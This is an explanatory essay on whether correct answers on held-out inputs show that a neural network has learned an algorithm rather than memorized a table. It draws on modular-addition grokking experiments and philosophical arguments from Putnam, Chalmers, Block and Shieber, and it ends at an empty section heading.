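# Correct answers on untrained inputs as the test of whether a neural network has learned an algorithm

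## The criterion and the terms needed to state it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a program runs it on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs match. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that gives the right answer for every input of some kind, the way long addition works for any two whole numbers. A network that answers every training example correctly may have learned an algorithm, or it may have stored the examples. The usual way to find out is to test it on inputs left out of training. One proposal turns this test into a criterion, under which a network has learned an algorithm if it gives the right answer on inputs that never appeared in its training.

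### A network that adds

The standard small example is adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. So 50 and 40 give 90, while 100 and 50 give 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, few enough to check every one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer (a very small version of the design behind language models) on a random 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest.

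The network receives each number as a separate symbol rather than as digits, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this kind of experiment, compares the task to a Sudoku, because the network receives part of an operation table and has to fill in the blanks.

Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, measured how well pure storage does on held-out inputs. They split 12,769 pairs into 3,830 for training and 8,939 held out, then made a lookup table, which stores one answer for each training pair and has none for the rest. On an unlisted pair all 113 possible answers tie, and their program breaks the tie by picking 0. Over five random splits the table got between 68 and 81 held-out pairs right, or 0.76% to 0.91%. Blind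 guessing gives 1 in 113, about 0.885%. The table was right only on pairs whose correct answer is 0. There are 113 such pairs in total, and a random split leaves about 79 of them in the held-out set. Five networks that Janati and colleagues trained to step 100,000, with a corrected loss calculation, all finished at 100% on the held-out pairs.

The table and the networks are equally perfect on the 3,830 training pairs. Only the other 8,939 separate them.

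### Fitting first, generalizing much later

A network can behave like a lookup table for a long time and then stop. Power and colleagues first reported this with division modulo 97, using half of the operation table for training. The network reached close to perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), but took nearly a million steps to do so on the other half. They called the late jump "grokking". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, measures the delay by dividing the time to reach a given accuracy on the held-out inputs by the time to reach it on the training inputs. The ratio is about a thousand for the division example.

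The modular-addition network follows the same course. Training accuracy soon reaches 100%, while held-out accuracy stays low for roughly 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and then climbs to nearly 100%. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) repeats the set-up with multiplication instead of addition. That network memorizes its training pairs by about epoch 500, and its error on the held-out pairs falls sharply between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

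Nanda and colleagues examined their network during the wait and found that it was still changing. They divide the run into memorization up to epoch 1,400, the slow formation of a general mechanism up to epoch 9,400, and a cleanup up to epoch 14,000 in which the memorized answers drop out. Held-out accuracy jumps during the cleanup. They attribute the shift to weight decay, a term in the training that steadily shrinks the weights and so favours a compact solution. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, held-out accuracy never jumped in their networks.

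The criterion does not require the delay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which uses 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs modulo 97 for training, notes that networks trained on larger fractions generalize without it. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, removed the delay by changing the architecture so that the network's internal vectors must keep a fixed length. Training and held-out accuracy then rise together from the start.

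The jump does not always happen. When Yildirim tried the same constraint on composing rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters, the networks fitted the training set perfectly but did not generalize in any run within the training window. Power and colleagues had a similar failure with x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Even when trained on 95% of the table, their networks did not fill in the rest within the allotted steps, and they concluded that the networks had just memorized the training data.

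Grokking provides a clean comparison. The modular-addition network has the same architecture, training set and perfect training accuracy at epochs 5,000 and 20,000, but it succeeds on the held-out pairs only at epoch 20,000. Training accuracy therefore cannot be the test of what it has learned. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a passage "from rote memorization to principled understanding". The held-out score alone does not support so strong a claim, which also relies on what Nanda and colleagues found in the weights.

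The change can also reverse. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, show a small network that starts to generalize and then goes back to memorizing. In one run by Janati and colleagues, held-out accuracy fell from 100% to 19% within ten steps and was back at 99.9% within 300. Training accuracy also fell, to 21%, so the network had broken down rather than gone back to memorizing. Because of such reversals, the claim that a network has learned addition applies only to one setting of its weights.

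### Function, procedure and mechanism

"What the network has learned" can refer to a function, a procedure or a mechanism. A function, in the mathematical sense, is only the pairing of inputs with answers. Addition modulo 113, for example, pairs (100, 50) with 37. The target function is the one that defines the correct answers. A procedure is a way of getting from input to answer, and one function usually has many. To add modulo 113, a person can add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, count forward around a dial with 113 marks, or look up the answer in a table of all 12,769 answers. The mechanism is the series of internal steps by which a particular trained network turns an input into an answer.

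In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. One repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. For 48 and 18, this gives 6 after three divisions. The other finds each remainder by repeated subtraction and needs five subtractions. Both compute the same function. Any program that follows the subtraction version also follows the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder, but a program that follows the remainder version need not follow the subtraction version. Seiller concludes that one program implements many algorithms at once, some more detailed than others. There may therefore be no single answer to which algorithm a network implements, even when its mechanism is fully known.

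Trained networks show the same variety. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that modest changes in architecture led them to learn different procedures. Some networks add two angles on a circle, and others find the midpoint between two points on it. Some run several imperfect copies of a procedure in parallel, which correct for one another's errors.

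Every network computes its output by a fixed series of steps, even one that has only memorized its training data, so saying that a network has learned "an algorithm" means little without a further condition. Seiller thinks the full list of a network's matrices should not count as an algorithm, because it does not make the computation intelligible. Seiller proposes the further condition of succinctness, which requires a description of the procedure that is far shorter than the program itself. Correct answers on untrained inputs are another candidate for this condition, and anyone can measure them without examining the network's internals.

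### Coverage

To state the criterion exactly, write h for the trained network, so that h(x) is its answer to input x, and f for the target function. The domain is the set of inputs on which the network is supposed to be right. The training set S is the inputs, with their answers, on which training took place. An untrained input is one that lies in the domain and does not occur in S. Finally, a weighting m gives each input in the domain a probability, namely the chance that the test will draw it. Then

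coverage(h) = P( h(x) = f(x) | x is not in S ), with x drawn according to m.

Coverage is the share of untrained inputs, under the stated weighting, that the network answers correctly. If all pairs count equally, the coverage of a modular-addition network is the number of held-out pairs it gets right divided by 8,939. A lookup table that gets 79 of these pairs right by chance has a coverage of 0.0088. If the training set includes the whole domain, no untrained inputs remain and coverage is undefined.

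The network's weights determine h, and a record of the training gives S. Somebody has to supply the other three ingredients.

The target function is the least obvious of these terms. The training data do not determine that it is addition, because the 3,830 training pairs are compatible with all 113^8,939 ways of filling in the other 8,939 cells. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory start from this kind of fact. The name of the operation also depends on how one reads the symbols. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo a prime p gives the same table as adding modulo p − 1 once the symbols are renamed, so a network that receives only arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish the two tasks.

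Researchers also choose the domain. For multiplication modulo 113, *The Discrete-Log Clock* leaves out zero and has 12,544 pairs, while Yildirim includes it and has 12,769. Neither domain contains 114, and these networks have no input symbol for it. Full coverage therefore means covering one finite table, which is much less than knowing how to add in the ordinary sense, where the method works for numbers of any size.

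The weighting matters most when a network answers some inputs correctly and others incorrectly. For example, the lookup table that answers 0 whenever it has no entry has 100% coverage under a weighting that draws only pairs whose correct answer is 0. Less obvious mismatches are easy to produce by accident. Test inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same weighting as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. The modular-addition experiments use in-distribution test inputs. Zhao points out that a random split of a finite table involves no shift between training and test, so a network's failure on the held-out pairs can't be explained by an unfamiliar kind of input.

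The criterion gives a yes-or-no answer, so it needs a threshold for coverage. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) takes the strictest position, arguing that mathematics, science and engineering need "universal correctness", whereas ordinary machine learning requires only that a model be right on most inputs that are likely to come up. On a finite table with every pair weighted equally, universal correctness requires a coverage of exactly 1 and no errors on the training pairs. Long addition meets that standard by design. A network that gets 8,930 of the 8,939 held-out pairs right does not, although it has plainly done something the lookup table cannot do.

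The criterion also covers inputs nobody ever tries, because it concerns what the network *would* answer. It therefore describes a disposition, meaning what a system would do if a given condition held, whether or not it ever holds. Sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water. Similarly, once the weights are fixed, there is a fact about what the network would output for the pair (100, 50) even if nobody enters it. With 12,769 pairs, the difference between what the network would output and what it has output hardly matters, since a computer can run the network on every pair.

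Larger domains do not allow this. There are 10²⁰ pairs of whole numbers of up to ten digits, and any test will include only a tiny fraction of them. A network with an error rate of 0.3% would get 1,000 random untrained pairs all right about one time in twenty, yet it would give 3 × 10¹⁷ wrong sums across the whole domain. So the measured score is an estimate of coverage, and a claim about all the remaining inputs needs further argument.

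### Where the disagreements lie

There are three main views of the criterion. The first is that coverage makes a procedure an algorithm for the target function, regardless of its internal mechanism. The second is that the mechanism determines whether the procedure is that algorithm, and correct answers are at best evidence about the mechanism. The third is that coverage depends on which target function, domain and weighting someone chose, so a score reflects the test as much as the network.

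These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the untrained inputs that count should be a random sample of inputs like those in training, or inputs picked because they differ from anything in training. The second is whether coverage is a property of the network, the test, or the training procedure that produced the network. The third is what to call a network that is right on 60% of the untrained inputs, which is far more than any lookup table could get right but too few to count as addition.

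## The view that correct answers on untrained inputs make a procedure an algorithm

The coverage view sets no condition on a procedure's internal mechanism. The argument for it is that a lookup table fails to be an algorithm only because it has no answers for pairs it doesn't list, so a procedure that answers those pairs correctly has what the table lacks.

The view also fits what people want from a trained network. Whoever trained the modular-addition network already had the answers to the 3,830 training pairs, so a network that could only repeat them would be useless. The network is useful for its answers to the other 8,939 pairs, and a short program can count how many of those are correct.

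Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defends a strong version of this position. A finite rulebook that lets its reader answer any arithmetic question must contain a method, because there are infinitely many such questions and a table needs an entry for each. Choi's measure divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's description. A table of the 100 single-digit products takes about 700 bits and scores roughly 0.01, and the score falls towards zero as the table grows. The description of a multiplication method stays the same length however many products it is used to compute, so the method's score rises without limit. Choi says that a system of this kind knows its domain, and that the table only memorizes.

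The argument from infinity doesn't work on a small domain, since a table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 would fit easily on any computer. The table is ruled out there because training supplied fewer than a third of the entries. Choi is also stricter than a supporter of coverage needs to be, since on the coverage view it is enough to be right on the whole of the stated domain. For Choi, an electronic circuit that correctly adds any two numbers of a fixed length doesn't count as knowing addition, because longer numbers need a larger circuit. The modular-addition network has a fixed domain too, so it would presumably count as computing without knowing.

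*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) makes the point with a made-up verb. An English speaker who learns that "blicket" is a verb immediately gives "blicketed" as its past tense. The paper treats what the speaker would say on an occasion that has never arisen as a counterfactual question, and argues that no record of past answers can settle it. Philosophers of computation had already reached much the same conclusion using examples about rocks.

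### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted to know what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. His example was the finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that fixes which state follows which. The simplest kind receives no input. A natural proposal is that an object runs such an automaton if someone can match its physical states to the automaton's states so that the changes line up. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary object would then run every automaton of this kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction in detail:

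1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven steps the automaton should go through A B A B A B A.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it.
3. Divide the seven minutes into one-minute stretches. Let s1 be the collection of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s7. By step 2, no two of these collections overlap.
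4. Define a new physical state, a, as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and another, b, as "s2 or s4 or s6".
5. Match a with A and b with B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through a b a b a b a, which is the run the automaton was supposed to make.

A different grouping in step 4 would give a different automaton, so the rock runs all of them. Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind is running the right program, since on this reasoning a rock would run that program too. The argument also applies beyond minds, because if everything runs every program, saying that a particular machine adds tells us nothing about it.

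The construction closely resembles the lookup table. Someone writes the matching after the run is over, with one entry for each minute of the run and none for 12:08. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the philosopher Jack Copeland objects to this kind of matching. He argues that the computational description contributes nothing, because the person who builds the matching supplies everything in it.

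### Transitions the system never makes

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only a trace, the series of states that came up on one run. An automaton's rule also fixes what follows from states that the run never reached, and an object that implements the automaton must have something in its physical make-up that corresponds to those parts of the rule.

He expresses this through what he calls strong conditionals. The statement "if the system is in state p, it goes into state q" is true as a description of the seven minutes if q followed p whenever p occurred, or if p never occurred. A strong conditional requires that the system *would* go into q however it came to be in p. The rock fails this requirement in two ways. Slightly different weather at 12:03 could have pushed it into a state outside both a and b, so even the transitions it made depended on that day's conditions. And if the automaton's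 rule also says that C leads to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to C.

Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is weaker than it looks. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably passes through a series of states whatever its surroundings do, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it has. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial. Suppose also that an automaton has two separate cycles, one alternating between A and B and the other between C and D. We can match the successive clock states with A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and with C, D, C, D and so on when it is at 2. The dial is actually at 1, so the object never enters C. But if the dial had been at 2, the clock would have taken the object from C to D as the rule requires, so every strong conditional holds. The same method works for any automaton without input, provided the dial has enough settings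 and the clock doesn't run out of states.

Chalmers concludes that automata without input are the wrong thing to look at, because each is just a set of unbranching paths, which a clock with a dial can follow. When an automaton takes input, its next state depends on both its present state and the input. An object that goes through its states regardless of input can't meet the conditionals for such a machine.

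Putnam's fallback claim about automata with input and output was that anything whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way implements the automaton. Chalmers finds that this is nearly true if the object also has a dial and keeps a record of every input so far. Each history of inputs then puts the object into a different state, and someone can match that state with whichever state the automaton would have reached after the same history. In his example, one machine outputs zero whatever it receives, while another laboriously works out whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero in either case. With a dial and an input record added, the first machine implements the second, even though it never tests whether a number is prime.

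To block this, Chalmers requires each internal state to be a list of components, each located in its own region of the object. The conditionals must hold for every combination of component values, including combinations that never occur. A fake can still pass, but only if every component records the previous state of all the others. With three components, the record triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers accepts that such fakes remain logically possible and leaves open what further condition would exclude them.

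The rock example supports coverage because it shows that matching what actually happened is easy and that an implementation has to be right about what would have happened. The prime-testing example is harder for a supporter of coverage, because its two machines agree on every possible input and still seem to differ in what they do. The supporter has to reply that both are algorithms for the same function (the one that is always zero) and that the criterion was never meant to identify which algorithm a network has learned. That reply is consistent, but it concedes that the criterion leaves out something people often want to know.

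### Bishop's rejoinder

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, denies that unused transitions can matter. He begins with Alan Turing's toy machine, a wheel that clicks through three positions unless a brake holds it. The machine's general description has branches because the next position depends on the brake. If the brake setting is fixed for the whole period, the branches disappear. With the brake off, the wheel goes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and any counting device can match that sequence in the way Putnam described.

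Bishop then imagines a robot, R1, whose program responds properly to its surroundings and is assumed, for the sake of argument, to give it conscious experience. R1 looks at a red square throughout and reports the colour. At each point where the program could branch, an engineer deletes the branch it doesn't take on this input. After enough deletions R1 has become R2, which can only follow one fixed sequence of steps. If counterfactuals matter to experience, the robot's experience of red must fade at some point during the deletions, even though each one removed only an unused branch. Bishop can't believe that it would. He concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience, and so that if running a program were enough for experience, any open physical system would have it too.

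Bishop anticipates the reply that R2 has lost its sensitivity to input. He imagines that the link between R1's camera and its image memory breaks, leaving the memory stuck on a red square. R1 now reports red whatever is in front of it, but its program is intact and reads the same data as before, so he sees no reason for its experience to change.

This argument does little to weaken the coverage view, whatever it does to theories of consciousness. Bishop says he is establishing a weaker result than Putnam's, about the trace of a program on one input over a limited time. An experience happens during that time, so it is at least reasonable to think that only events during that time could affect it. Knowing how to add, however, is a disposition that extends to other inputs, which is what the criterion tests, and the deletions remove it. If they are made to the modular-addition network while it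 works on (100, 50), the remaining device always outputs 37. It is indistinguishable from the original network on that pair, but it is right on only 113 of the 12,769 pairs in the full table, and nobody would say that it adds.

The thought experiment also depends on unused branches being separate parts that someone can cut away. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) discusses a related argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, whose imaginary machine "Olympia" has idle parts that carry its unused alternatives. The paper answers that in a genuine case, idle parts don't carry the alternatives. The same tends to be true of trained networks. Many of the weights that turn (100, 50) into 37 also help produce the answers to other pairs, so an engineer couldn't remove the network's ability to handle those pairs without changing the present calculation.

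### From unvisited states to untrained inputs

The argument about unvisited states applies only partly to untrained inputs, because the two are different. In both cases, though, agreement with a finite record proves little. Putnam could match any automaton to the states a rock passes through in seven minutes, and a lookup table can match any function on 3,830 training pairs. The way to tell whether either is a real implementation is to test cases outside the record.

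Chalmers's requirement rules out rocks, but not networks that have only memorized. At epoch 5,000 the modular-addition network failed on most held-out pairs, yet its weights already determined an output for every pair. It therefore met all the strong conditionals for a machine that adds on the training pairs and mostly does something else on the others. To rule out memorizers as well, someone has to add that the machine must compute the target function. That assumes an answer to Saul Kripke's sceptic, who doubts that any past sums show which function a person was computing.

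Strong conditionals also don't distinguish trained from untrained inputs, because they concern what a system would do now, regardless of its training history. A table with an entry for every input, like the one Ned Block imagined for conversation, may satisfy them as well as any method does. Chalmers thinks the finite version is a slightly unclear case and finds even the infinite version troubling.

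So the special importance of *untrained* inputs needs a separate defence, and an example involving a bucket of water provides one. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* describes an argument by Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) in which the bucket works as a vending machine. A Coke costs 15 cents, and customers drop 5-cent and 10-cent coins into the water. Each sequence of coins makes its own pattern of ripples, and a device at the surface sorts the patterns into "nothing", "a Coke" and "a Coke and 5 cents change". With the right sorting, the bucket responds correctly to every sequence of coins, so it has the input-output dispositions that the rock lacked.

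Schiller's remedy is to count two physical states as the same computational state only if swapping them would leave the rest of the system's behaviour unchanged. Swapping two of the water states that both stand for "5 cents so far" changes the later ripples, so the sorting device would need rebuilding. A supporter of coverage has a simpler remedy, which is to require that test inputs be untrained. Whoever built the sorting device had to know which ripples follow each sequence of coins and what a vending machine should do in response. If the builder had left some sequences out, the device would have no basis for sorting their ripples, and a test on those sequences would expose this. The requirement therefore excludes systems whose makers put in every answer by hand, while requiring only correct output does not.

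Putnam's problem also arises in the study of neural networks. To check whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers look for a map between its internal activity and the algorithm's intermediate steps. They then replace part of the activity with what another input would have produced, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions that include the network already giving the right answers. For a network that adds correctly modulo 113 on every input, adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 when the sum is 113 or more would therefore fit as well as counting round a dial. If the maps are unrestricted, only correct output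 distinguishes one network from another.

One task in Sutter and colleagues' experiments was to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With sufficiently complex maps, they got perfect agreement between an algorithm for this task and language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. But when they fitted a map on one set of names and tested it on a different set, the agreement broke down, so the map had the same fault as the lookup table.

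In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) keep the permissive notion of implementation but deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. A supporter of coverage can mostly accept this conclusion. People see only a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do elsewhere. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do, and a researcher credits the child with a general method for comparing pairs. The child should then also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the original test did not measure the competence it was meant to measure. Geiger and colleagues go beyond the coverage view by holding that the way a network encodes an algorithm affects whether it can take in new inputs, and that the internals therefore remain relevant to prediction.

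### Tasks with nothing to generalize from

A learner could work out the target functions discussed so far from examples, but some functions can't be learned this way. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind encountered such a function while studying how Pythia 2.8B, a language model, recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. The team narrowed the lookup down to five layers with about 50,000 neurons but could not explain how those layers did it. It then asked whether the task itself caused the difficulty.

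The researchers define a pure memorization task as one in which earlier examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing how often each answer occurs overall. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In a generalization task, the examples contain rules that help with new ones.

If the 113 × 113 table is filled with numbers drawn at random from 0 to 112, and a learner is trained on 3,830 of the cells, those cells carry no information about the other 8,939. Any learner, however good, can be expected to get about 79 of the others right, the same as by guessing, and could do better only by luck. No procedure that learns from the examples can therefore be expected to pass the test on a pure memorization task, so coverage depends partly on the task.

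A supporter might say that this does not count against the view on its own terms, because a random table has no underlying method to learn.

A low score alone isn't enough to distinguish a network that failed to learn a rule from a task that has no rule to learn. Power and colleagues' networks failed on x³ + xy² + y, but that table does follow a rule, so the failure lay with the networks or their training. On the random table, the failure would lie with the task. High scores need to be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer. If nine in ten athletes played basketball, a program that always answered "basketball" would score about 0.9 without having learned anything about any athlete.

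Many real tasks fall in between, and Google DeepMind's team calls these "memorisation with rules of thumb". Adding "s" gives the right plural for most English nouns, but a learner has to memorize exceptions such as "child". A learner who knows the rule but has never seen "children" will say "childs". The best coverage the learner can expect is roughly the share of untrained nouns that follow the rule, and getting better at finding rules won't raise it to 1. The team thinks the athletes belong here too, because a surname gives a slight hint of a person's sport, though they are close to pure memorization.

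The same team points out that a lookup table can exactly describe any neuron over a finite set of inputs, which seems at first to undermine the contrast between tables and algorithms. The table lists the neuron's output for each input, say 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. Each layer's output is then a sum of such tables, and so is the network's. This is also true of networks that generalize. One could describe each neuron of the modular-addition network by a list of 12,769 numbers.

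Every network on a finite domain is in a sense a lookup table, so a critic who says that the network is "really just a lookup table" is right, but the description can't distinguish memorizing from generalizing. The two differ in where the entries come from. In a stored table, the training data supplied each answer, whereas someone has to run the network to fill in a neuron's list for the 8,939 held-out pairs. Google DeepMind's team adds that a generalizing network may also allow a more useful description. For example, a neuron in an image classifier might respond to vertical edges on the left of the picture, and that description is far easier to grasp than a list of the neuron's outputs for 70,000 images. The team argues that the list is the only description available for a pure memorization task.

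## The view that the internal mechanism decides, whatever the coverage

Many people would deny that a device can add if it only looks up sums in a complete table, even though it never gives a wrong answer. On the mechanism view they are right, and no score on any set of inputs can settle what a network has learned. The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosophy of mind and concerns conversation.

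### Block's machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), starts from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Simple tricks can take a machine some way. A program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code, mainly by looking for key words such as "father". Block therefore sets aside the idea that passing a test is enough for intelligence. His target is the stronger claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He offers a counterexample:

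1. Take every sequence of sentences that people could type one after another within an hour. There are finitely many, because there are only finitely many strings of letters that anyone could type in that time.
2. A team of programmers picks out the sequences in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record these conversations on tape.
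3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If the machine makes a clever pun, the cleverness belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of how well he plays.

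Block stipulates that his machine, unlike Putnam's rock, would also have responded properly to all the remarks that the judge could have made but didn't. More test questions, or stranger ones, therefore won't expose it within the hour. If Block is right, a system can have every disposition that a behavioural test is meant to detect and still lack the ability in question. On the mechanism view, a device that stores all 12,769 sums modulo 113 likewise doesn't add, even though it is right on every pair.

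Block's example doesn't quite test the criterion, though, because his programmers supplied every answer, as the builder of the bucket's sorting device did. His machine therefore has no untrained inputs, and its coverage is undefined. A supporter of coverage can agree with Block about the toaster and still keep the criterion. To count against the criterion, the table would need entries that nobody supplied. Block allows for this, since he notes that it is logically possible for the recorded strings to come into existence by themselves. Such a table would have an empty training set and full coverage. The equivalent for addition is a network that stores its 3,830 training pairs and gets the other 8,939 answers right by luck. The chance of this is one in 113^8,939, so nobody will ever meet such a network. But anyone who thinks it would not have learned to add has accepted that learning an algorithm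 means something other than having full coverage.

Block holds a modest version of the mechanism view, claiming only that at least one kind of internal process rules out intelligence. He doesn't require a machine to work as people do, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds ran on quite different principles. He says his machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing but admits he can't say much about what that richness is, so his view doesn't define which processes would qualify as intelligent.

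### Whether the fault shows in the machine's behaviour

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. On this reading, the example supports a form of behaviourism.

A different test would find faults in the machine's behaviour. It runs out of replies after an hour, and none of its replies mention anything that happened after the programmers finished. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds that the judges must not compare their conversations, because one table governs them all and the repetition might expose the machine.

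Block anticipated the complaint about the time limit. No human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. An opponent can answer that people have a mechanism that would keep working if they had unlimited memory and never died, while any particular table must run out. Block agrees, but says that the opponent can only state this difference by separating a language mechanism from the memory and motives that limit it, which is already a claim about internal processes.

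Both sides have a point about ordinary addition. A table of sums of six-digit numbers has no entry for 1,000,000 + 1, while long addition handles it easily, so a supporter of coverage can tell the two apart by testing larger numbers. But a network with a fixed number of input positions also fails on numbers that don't fit, and the claim that it would succeed with more positions is a claim about its mechanism. For addition modulo 113, the domain can't be widened. A complete table and a genuine method give the same answer on every possible input, so behaviour alone can't distinguish them.

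### A table too large to exist

Another reply to Block accepts that his machine is conceivable but points out that nobody could build it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes the underlying dispute with two comparisons. Critics of the Turing Test think intelligence is like a cold. A boy can fake the symptoms to get out of school, but he has a cold only if he has the germ. Defenders think intelligence is like fluency in Italian, since nobody can speak perfect Italian for an hour without being fluent.

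Shieber concedes that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He therefore adds the condition that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, which rules out memorizing. Block had considered a similar condition and called it a surrender, because it restricts the internal process. Shieber answers that an outside test can still show that a machine meets an internal condition, given some weak assumptions about what is physically possible. This seems right, and it matters for neural networks because in practice we usually want to know what we can infer from a score.

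The calculations that accompany Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) show how little conversation the table could cover. Speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, at 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word. Every extra bit doubles the number of conversations the table must cover, so a table of N entries covers only log₂ N bits of talk. A table that filled the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across), would cover 37 seconds. A universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds. If the machine also has to fetch each reply from distant parts of the table in time to give it, the limit falls to 27 seconds. At a more ordinary density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, a table with a radius of one mile would cover less than six seconds.

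McDermott gets a similar result for typed conversation. Even if messages are limited to 500 characters and consist mostly of common words, the judge can type about 10^367 different ones. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10^185 Planck volumes, so it could not hold a reply to each possible first message.

Block responds that he needs only logical possibility, because the claim he attacks is about the concept of intelligence. He is right that the size of the table doesn't matter to that claim. But someone testing a real network wants to know how it gets its answers, and can safely reject an explanation that needs more storage than the universe has.

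### How much a network can store

A full table of answers for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits, so the table needs about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. A table for adding two whole numbers of up to six digits has 10¹² entries, one for each ordered pair, and each sum takes 21 bits. This table needs 2.1 × 10¹³ bits, or about 2.6 terabytes.

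Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can store. They trained transformers on random sequences, which have no rule to find, and increased the amount of data until the amount stored stopped rising. GPT-type networks levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits for such estimates. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a much lower figure of 0.785 bits for small transformers that learned random answers in the format of modular arithmetic problems. The table below uses the 3.6 and 0.785 figures.

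| Table to be stored | Size in bits | Parameters needed at 3.6 bits each | Parameters needed at 0.785 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 87,000 | 24,000 | 111,000 |
| Addition of numbers up to six digits | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 5.8 trillion | 27 trillion |

A small network could easily hold the whole table modulo 113. The smallest network Morris and colleagues trained had 80,400 parameters and stored 339,000 bits, almost four times what the table needs. A network's size therefore can't rule out such a table, although the gaps in its training set can.

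For six-digit sums, the size argument works even when nobody knows what was in the training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model with 8 billion parameters could store about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, enough for the answers to roughly one in 700 of the possible sums. If it gets half of a large random sample of these sums right, it can't be reading them from a stored table.

Song and Ye's experiments come close to supporting the same argument for small networks. They trained transformers on half of the table for modular division. With 113 as the modulus, that half contains 6,328 answers, or about 43,000 bits. At the storage rate they measured, a network would need 55,000 parameters to store them. The smallest networks that did nearly perfectly on both halves had slightly fewer parameters, so by this estimate they could not have stored even the training answers. This is much weaker evidence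 than a shortfall of terabytes, because the margin is thin and the rate is an average over many runs.

Having enough capacity to store the whole training set doesn't show that a network has memorized it, either. Many of Song and Ye's networks had that capacity but generalized without any delay. Generalization was consistently delayed only in networks large enough to memorize about as fast as they could generalize, or faster.

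### Compressed tables

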